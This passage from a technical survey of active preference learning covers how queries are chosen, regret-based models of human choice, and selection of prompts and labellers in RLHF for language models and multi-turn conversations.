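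The Bradley–Terry model predicts such errors, but some selection rules don't account for them. Mu and colleagues analyse an ensemble whose members estimate each clip's return with independent errors of equal size. Its members disagree most about the winner when the true returns are equal, so selecting by disagreement favours the pairs that people find hardest. Assuming independent errors is too strong for real ensembles, because each network gives two identical clips the same score. When two clips differ a lot, the difference in their returns also tends to be more uncertain, which is why disagreement was higher for the pair B and G than for the pair A and B in the courier example.

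Their experiments suggest that the problem still occurs in practice. They used a program that answered at random whenever two trajectories had similar returns. Depending on the task, only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement had returns different enough to avoid a random answer. Their own method first teaches the robot a range of distinct skills, then favours pairs with high uncertainty and a large predicted difference in return. This raised the share to between 29% and 48%, and people also found its pairs easier to tell apart.

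In the 2019 user study by Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal chose several questions in which participants could not tell the two trajectories apart. Information gain avoided this problem.

People also take longer to answer when the choice is close. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people made 8.7 comparisons or 14 ratings of single clips per minute. With the Cheetah robot, whose clips often looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Bıyık and colleagues' method can allow for this by subtracting a penalty, such as the expected answering time, from each question's information gain.

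Evaluators may spend only a small part of their time answering questions. In *RIME* (2024), each person took about 5 minutes to label clips of a hopping robot, but the whole session took about 20 because they had to wait while the agent trained. Good selection saves more time when each question takes longer to answer. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates two minutes per question. In simulation, its best rule needed 545 fewer questions than random selection, which would save about 18 hours at that rate. Information gain did less well than that rule. It saved questions when the reward depended on few features, but needed more questions than random selection in the test with the most features.

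### "About equal" and skipped questions

An evaluator who has to choose between two equally good runs can only guess. Letting them answer "about equal" avoids the guess and gives the algorithm information. Suppose again that the courier robot has five equally likely weights for a near-miss, from −3 to +1. Under Bıyık and colleagues' model of ties, a single "about equal" for C and D raises the probability of the true weight, −2, from 20% to 49%. A forced choice would change it to 14% if the evaluator picked C and 33% if they picked D.

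In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, letting evaluators declare a tie consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) tested whether the ties were also useful to learn from, by comparing an algorithm that used them with one that discarded them. Learning from ties improved results on three of four tasks and made little difference on the fourth. The evaluators in these tests were programs that followed the assumed model of ties, and the user study with people did not let participants declare a tie.

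A skipped question is harder to interpret than a tie, because the evaluator may find the runs equally good or may not understand what the clips show. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues offered both "same" and "can't tell" as answers, and excluded the "can't tell" answers from the data.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

That study tested whether people compare summed rewards at all. Knox and colleagues proposed the assumption that contrastive preference learning later adopted, that people judge how far decisions fall short of the best available ones. They call a clip's total shortfall its regret, which is different from an agent's regret during learning. If transitions are deterministic,

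regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s onwards. The probability of preferring τ to τ′ is then σ(regret of τ′ − regret of τ).

The two models can give opposite answers. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, a van loses 1 for each move on an ordinary road and another 1 for crossing a roadblock, and gains 50 when it reaches its destination. Suppose the van is six moves away, and its best route crosses a roadblock because a detour would lose more. One clip shows three moves along this route, including the roadblock. The other shows three moves in the opposite direction on a clear road, which the van will have to retrace. The optimal value at the start is 44.

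| Clip | Summed reward | Optimal value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −4 | 48 | 0 |
| Away from the destination | −3 | 41 | 6 |

If people compare summed rewards, they have a 73% chance of preferring the van that drives away, but if they compare regret, they have a 99.8% chance of preferring the one that drives towards its destination.

Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of the game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person gave. The regret model fit people's answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual answers well. For a given difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved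 the van's position more.

The van's moves had no random outcomes, so the study cannot show whether people judged the decisions or the position the van ended up in. With random outcomes, the two judgments could differ, because a good decision can lead to a bad position.

### What the learned reward gets wrong

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes that they compare summed rewards, it learns each action's advantage instead of its reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the example, the algorithm learns 0 for each move towards the destination, even the one over the roadblock, and −2 for each move away. The true rewards are −1 for an ordinary move in either direction and −2 for the roadblock.

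The van still takes the right route, because the best action in every state has the highest learned reward. It may also learn faster, since the immediate rewards are enough to identify the best action. But the learned reward, like any learned advantage, is tied to the old task. If the destination moved to the other end of the road, the learned reward would still penalise every move towards it by 2.

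Comparisons of equal-length clips leave a constant undetermined, and that constant can do harm even if the task doesn't change. If it made every fitted value 1.5 too high, the van could gain 1 per round trip by driving back and forth, so it would never arrive.

In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared a policy trained with the learned function as its reward with one that took the action with the highest learned value. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those this bias towards or against finishing correctly predicted which policy did better. The harm is therefore often modest. Extending the clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps reduces it further, because these steps help determine the constant.

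### How selection can make a wrong model worse

A wrong preference model can do more damage when the algorithm also uses it to choose questions. Suppose the delivery algorithm describes clips only by their number of moves and roadblocks, and is trying to learn the penalty for crossing a roadblock. It would choose the two clips in the table because they have the same number of moves and differ by one roadblock. An evaluator who judges by regret almost always prefers the clip with the roadblock, so the algorithm infers a reward of +6 for crossing one. More pairs like this would make it more confident in that estimate. Random pairs would include some in which the van crosses a roadblock for no reason, and the evaluator's answers to those would be evidence against the +6.

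*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in general. For example, suppose a quantity equals x² for x between 0 and 1, and a learner fits a straight line to it. If the relationship were a line, the most informative measurements would be at the two ends. Measuring only there gives the line y = x, whose average squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best line. Measurements spread evenly over the range would find the best line.

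They found the same problem in simulated preference learning. The algorithm asked whether a person would accept a gamble, and assumed that people maximise expected utility. When the simulated people did so, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random, and both methods ended with nearly the best possible predictions. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, information gain gave worse predictions than random selection after 100 questions. The harm was generally greater when the model fitted less well.

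*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also found that active selection did worse relative to random selection as the errors in the assumed model grew. When those errors were small, active selection could still be more accurate than random selection after 30 comparisons.

Sloman and colleagues suggest assuming that answers are noisier than they seem, which reduced the harm in their simulations but slows learning. They also recommend mixing in exploratory questions. Another option is a more flexible reward model. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a linear model's preference error levelled off above 10%, while a Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships, continued to improve.

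### Asking the same person twice

The Preference-to-Reward Interface and LRPO-OD both treat repeated answers about a pair as independent, which they are not if the evaluator remembers the first one. If any two of a person's answers about a pair have correlation ρ, then n answers give an average as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers would. With ρ = 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

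Repetition can also distort the estimated reward. B's return is 1 higher than A's, so an evaluator who decides afresh each time would choose B ten times in a row only 4% of the time. An evaluator who always repeats the first answer would choose B all ten times 73% of the time, and the algorithm would then greatly overestimate B's advantage. Asking ten different people avoids the problem of memory, but it works only if they want the same thing.

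### Designing easier questions

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, make comparisons clearer by choosing the environment as well as the trajectories. Their method works as follows:

1. It draws reward weights from the current posterior and keeps a varied subset of them.
2. It plans the best trajectory for each of these weights in a simulated environment, and finds the pair with the highest information gain.
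3. It repeats this in other environments, using Bayesian optimisation to choose which to try, and shows the person the best pair it has found.

For a delivery robot, the method can change which streets have grass or asphalt. If the real map never requires a choice between a short asphalt route and a longer paved one, the method can create a map that does. Each trajectory is also the best one under some plausible reward, so it looks purposeful.

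In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One comparison method used random trajectories in randomly altered environments, and the other followed a policy based on the average reward estimate. To compare the learned reward with a known one, Tung and colleagues told participants which preferences to express, such as avoiding asphalt. The table shows medians.

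| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned reward, tabletop task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the assigned reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its accuracy advantage over the random method on the tabletop task. The navigation result shows why tests with people matter. The random method was competitive with CRED there when the evaluators were simulated, but its trajectories did not have to reach a goal, and people found them harder to interpret.

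### Directing attention

A person may also overlook the feature a question is meant to test. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has already seen demonstrations and can detect which features the teacher neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. Information gain then favours questions about the neglected features. Before each set of questions, the robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

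Twelve people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee, answering ten questions for each of two tasks with the corrected prior, with explanations, with both, and with neither. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload (both p = 0.002). But participants did not significantly prefer any version overall, and some disliked focusing on one feature because they wanted to balance several. The experiment gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer.

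Focusing on one feature has another drawback. If the courier's evaluator looks only at near-misses, they will usually prefer D to C, although the two runs are equally good overall. The answer shows that they dislike near-misses, but not how many deliveries would make up for one. Merker and colleagues found in simulations that adding explanations to the standard method made learning level off at a lower point. They suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain.

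Another approach is to train people to answer the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught one group to compare summed rewards and another to compare regret, with ten people in each. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than an untrained group did (p < 0.01). But only the regret training led to better learned rewards, and its effect did not carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect that learning both the method and a second game tired the participants. Changing only the wording of the question helped only in some settings.

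### When evaluators disagree

When an algorithm pools several people's answers, it can learn a compromise that looks like one person's real preference. Suppose one courier evaluator doesn't mind near-misses, while another gives each a weight of −4. The first prefers C to D 98% of the time and the second only 2% of the time. Together they split evenly, as a single evaluator with a weight of −2 would. If the algorithm records who gave each answer, a few questions are enough to tell the two apart. *RIME* avoided the problem by training a separate agent for each of its five labellers, so no agent could learn from anyone else's answers.

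## Language models as a special case

Learning from comparisons is best known as a way to train language models. An evaluator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to write responses like it. Several difficulties of a general MDP disappear in this setting, although some return when the model holds a conversation.

### Text generation as an MDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q∗* (2024) defines the corresponding MDP. The state is all the text so far, starting with the prompt. The action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A complete response is a trajectory.

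Appending a token always has the same result, so the only randomness after the prompt comes from the model's choice of tokens. One can therefore treat a whole response as a single action with a single reward, which makes the problem a contextual bandit with the prompt as the context. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of this view is that the learner does not need to explore the environment's dynamics.

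*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewarding individual tokens instead of whole responses, because the bandit view ignores that the model writes its response step by step. But comparisons of complete responses do not determine how the reward is divided among the tokens, just as comparisons of complete trajectories could not show whether the courier earns its reward for loading a parcel or for handing it over.

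### Conversations and tools

In a conversation, the dynamics are random again, because the model does not control what the user says next. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats each of the model's replies as one action, and the transition adds the user's answer. A single response to a prompt is the special case with one step. The same formulation also describes an agent that uses tools. Its action may be a request to another program, and the next state includes what that program returns.

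Lang and colleagues argue that raters should compare whole conversations. If a chatbot asks for more details instead of answering, a rater who sees only that turn cannot tell whether the question was worth asking.

They tested this with a simulated teacher and student, using a larger language model, Gemini Ultra, to judge the conversations. When the teacher had 3 billion parameters, training on whole conversations beat training on single turns in 82% of comparisons. With 770 million parameters, it did so in only 55%. Another single-turn method continued both versions of a conversation to the end before comparing them. It still lost to whole-conversation training 59% of the time when a smaller model judged, perhaps because such judgements go out of date as the teacher's later behaviour changes.

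Lang and colleagues' best algorithm sampled conversations from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. They suspect that two conversations from a nearly deterministic policy are too alike to be informative.

The reckless courier problem returns when replies are random. An assistant that guesses what an ambiguous request means may win most comparisons against one that asks for clarification, even if its rare wrong guesses are disastrous. The best algorithm has this weakness because it looks for a von Neumann winner. The version that fits a reward to the comparisons is less vulnerable, provided the reward reflects how bad those wrong guesses are.

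### What becomes easier and what stays hard

A language model can restart from any prompt and sample as many responses as the budget allows, whereas a courier robot may need many runs to reach the place a query is about. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs, and an algorithm can score every pair instead of carrying out the intractable search over policies.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, but the samples include only responses the model is already likely to write. A response that the model writes once in a million attempts is as hard to find as the harbour district was for the courier.

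Most of the theory also assumes fixed features. Researchers usually take them from the output of a language model's second-to-last layer, and the unknown weights θ are the weights of a new last layer. In practice, training often adjusts the lower layers too, so the features of every pair shift. A design matrix built from the old features no longer records what the answers have measured. The algorithm can recompute the matrix from the stored text, but it chose its earlier questions to cover the old features.

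Designers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The learner maximises

average reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and one has a reward higher by 1. The optimal model writes the better one 73% of the time if λ = 1, and 99.995% of the time if λ = 0.1.

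The penalty makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, whereas in an ordinary MDP it would leave the optimal policy unchanged. So questions that reveal only the ratio of the weights, like C against D for the courier, are not enough unless the designer tunes λ separately.

### Choosing prompts and labellers

Designers commonly draw prompts at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that this can leave a large error. In their example, each of N prompts has two possible responses. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are proportional to (0.5, 0.87), so the better response is better by the same margin on every prompt. A learner that never queries the unusual prompt,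 and receives only correct answers, estimates weights proportional to (1, 0) and therefore picks the wrong response to that prompt.

With 10,000 prompts and 500 questions, this happens at least 90% of the time, and the loss on the unusual prompt is 9.2. Das and colleagues measure performance on the worst prompt, but the loss averaged over all prompts is less than 0.001. The example matters if the unusual prompt is, say, a medical emergency, but it does not show that choosing prompts at random harms average performance. The error disappears once the budget is large enough to reach every prompt.

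Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), selects the prompt and pair of responses whose return difference is most uncertain. With T labeled comparisons and d features, its loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms. They tested it on film reviews with GPT-2, a small early language model, and a program that judged how positive each text was. With 5% of the available labels, APO's reward model was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, with a 2-billion-parameter model, policies trained with APO won 60% of comparisons against policies trained with random selection. Another reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers had filled more than half of the training pool with near-ties, which made selection more valuable than in an ordinary pool.

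Other methods from 2024 applied D-optimal design. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) leaves out the slope of the preference curve, as *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* does. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes it, also chooses who should answer. It gives each labeller a reliability b for each topic, and the probability of an answer becomes σ(b⟨θ, x⟩). The information in the answer is then

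b² σ′(b⟨θ, x⟩) x xᵀ

The most reliable labeller is not always the most informative. If two responses are equally good, a labeller with b = 2 provides four times as much information as one with b = 1. But if their returns differ by 3, the less reliable labeller provides about 4.6 times as much, because the more reliable one's answer is almost entirely predictable.

The paper tested this on 42,306 comparisons derived from people's scores of chatbot responses. Each method could use 5,000 of these comparisons to train a reward function on 3,072 fixed features from Gemma-7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It then picked the response with the highest learned reward from the two to four responses to each prompt. The table shows the average human score of these picks for two batch sizes.

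| What the method selected | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and labellers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Labellers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Conversations only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Conversations, ignoring the slope | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Conversations, by APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Selecting both gained 0.5 to 1 point over random selection. Selecting only conversations gained almost nothing at best, and APO did clearly worse than random selection, despite its success on film reviews. Selecting both also requires an estimate of each labeller's reliability, and the 5,000 answers do not appear to include the data for that estimate.

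These budgets provide only 1.6 answers per feature, fewer than the two needed for a finite estimate with Gaussian features under Candès and Sur's result. The proof that the dual design is optimal applies as the number of answers goes to infinity, so it has little bearing on this experiment.

### Near-ties or clear differences

D-optimal design aims to reduce uncertainty about every return difference. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that a reward model often only has to get the sign of the difference right. If one response is known to be better by somewhere between 1 and 5, the sign is already settled and more questions about that pair won't help determine it. They could help if the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, even though that range is narrower. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its return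 difference, which directs questions towards near-ties. With the same number of labels, their methods ranked responses more accurately than existing methods on both real and synthetic data.

However, ranking every pair correctly requires many answers. If two responses differ by 0.1, estimating the difference to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,600 direct answers, yet choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.1. People also make the most mistakes when two responses are nearly equal.

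Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that pairs of clearly different responses were more useful for training. For each prompt, they generated responses with 30 language models and tested different rules for selecting one pair. A large language model judged the pairs. They used the results to train a reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses without fitting a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on four benchmarks for the language model and one for the reward model.

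| Rule | Pair it selects | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best responses under two random draws of the reward | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | The best response under one draw and the worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
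| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Double Thompson sampling, which resembles the rule in Dueling Posterior Sampling, did worse than random selection because it often paired two strong responses.

DeltaQwen uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it produced the best language model. The benefit of a large difference between responses therefore cannot come mainly from the information in the answer, which is almost predictable. DPO trains on the pair itself, so it can learn from seeing a good response next to a bad one even when it is already clear which is better. The advantage was less general than the table suggests, since DeltaQwen did much worse with two other training algorithms. For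 reward models, where the answer matters, selection reduced the number of pairs needed by far less. They needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

### Large savings and no savings

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in the number of answers needed. Its algorithm samples sixteen responses to each prompt and asks about the pair for which the predictions of an ensemble of 100 small networks differ most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, it might ask about "positive" and "neutral" but not "positive" and "positive sentiment". It updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 answers. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the result of 200,000 answers about the starting model's responses.

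This tenfold saving comes from both better questions and continual updating. Asghari and colleagues found that continual updating with random pairs also beat the older method, and they attribute large gains to both changes. They project a thousandfold saving at a million answers by extending the fitted curves well beyond the data. All the answers came from a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The same model evaluated the final responses, so the test would not reveal any mistakes it makes about people's preferences.

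*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an active selection rule with random selection on four models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained by online DPO, which keeps collecting pairs from the current model, and the judges were reward models and versions of GPT-5. The active rule did not consistently make the trained model beat the starting one more often, and each cycle of asking and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, models trained on random pairs won more often.

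Active selection did prevent some failures. On a harmlessness task, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost an average of about 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues leave open how models with 70 billion parameters or more would behave.

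The two results are compatible because the rules measure different things. Asghari and colleagues measure disagreement about which response the evaluator will prefer. Oh and colleagues first pick prompts to which the model gives highly varied responses, then pick the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. A request for a poem has many possible responses even if the model can perfectly predict the evaluator's preferences, so variety is a poor measure of how informative the evaluator's answer would be.

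Oh and colleagues attribute their rule to a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues, but *CoAct* (2026) cites the same paper for a different rule, which picks the pairs whose order is least certain, meaning those with the smallest difference. A result for one method called "active preference learning" may therefore not apply to another with the same name.

### Which guarantees survive in conversations

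None of these selection experiments chose between whole conversations, and Asghari and colleagues leave conversations and agents to future work. Theory for single responses does not necessarily apply to either. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) allows random prompts but requires deterministic transitions afterwards. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes versions of DPO that compare entire dialogues, but Lang and colleagues point out that a true multi-turn method must also deal with the user's words, which the model does not control.

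The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues allow random replies, but they assume fixed features, and training the lower layers of the reward model changes the features. Even with fixed features, the regret bound of √(κd³T) is very loose for Gemma-7b, where d = 3,072. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below 1 per round only after more than 100 billion rounds.

The RL oracle is also a strong assumption. In practice, Asghari and colleagues adjust their language model only slightly after each batch. No one has proved that a few such adjustments bring a large neural network close to the optimum.

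The penalty for leaving the starting model causes less trouble in the low-regret proof than in the pure-exploration variant. The penalty depends on the policy but not on the reward weights, so the largest penalised advantage over a comparison policy is still a convex function of the weights, and the tangent-plane argument still works if the oracle maximises the penalised reward. The pure-exploration variant needs policies that go wherever the reward is uncertain, but the penalty pulls them back towards text the starting model is likely to produce. Without the penalty, that variant might explore by writing nonsense or insults, which is acceptable only if no real users read them.

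Lang and colleagues prove that their main algorithm converges to a penalised von Neumann winner in conversations with random replies. The proof assumes a finite MDP and exact preference probabilities, so it does not show how many comparisons the algorithm needs.

For single responses, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows polynomially with all the model's parameters, avoiding exponential dependence on the range of returns. In a long conversation, that range can grow with every turn, which weakens the general bounds of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues because they contain κ.

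Conversations with real users also limit restarts. A designer can return a language model to any earlier point in a dialogue, but the user will still remember what happened next. Simulated users solve this problem, as they did for Lang and colleagues, but the model may learn behavior that suits simulated users better than real ones. For example, a model trained to teach a simulated student who enjoys being questioned may do badly with a real student who does not.
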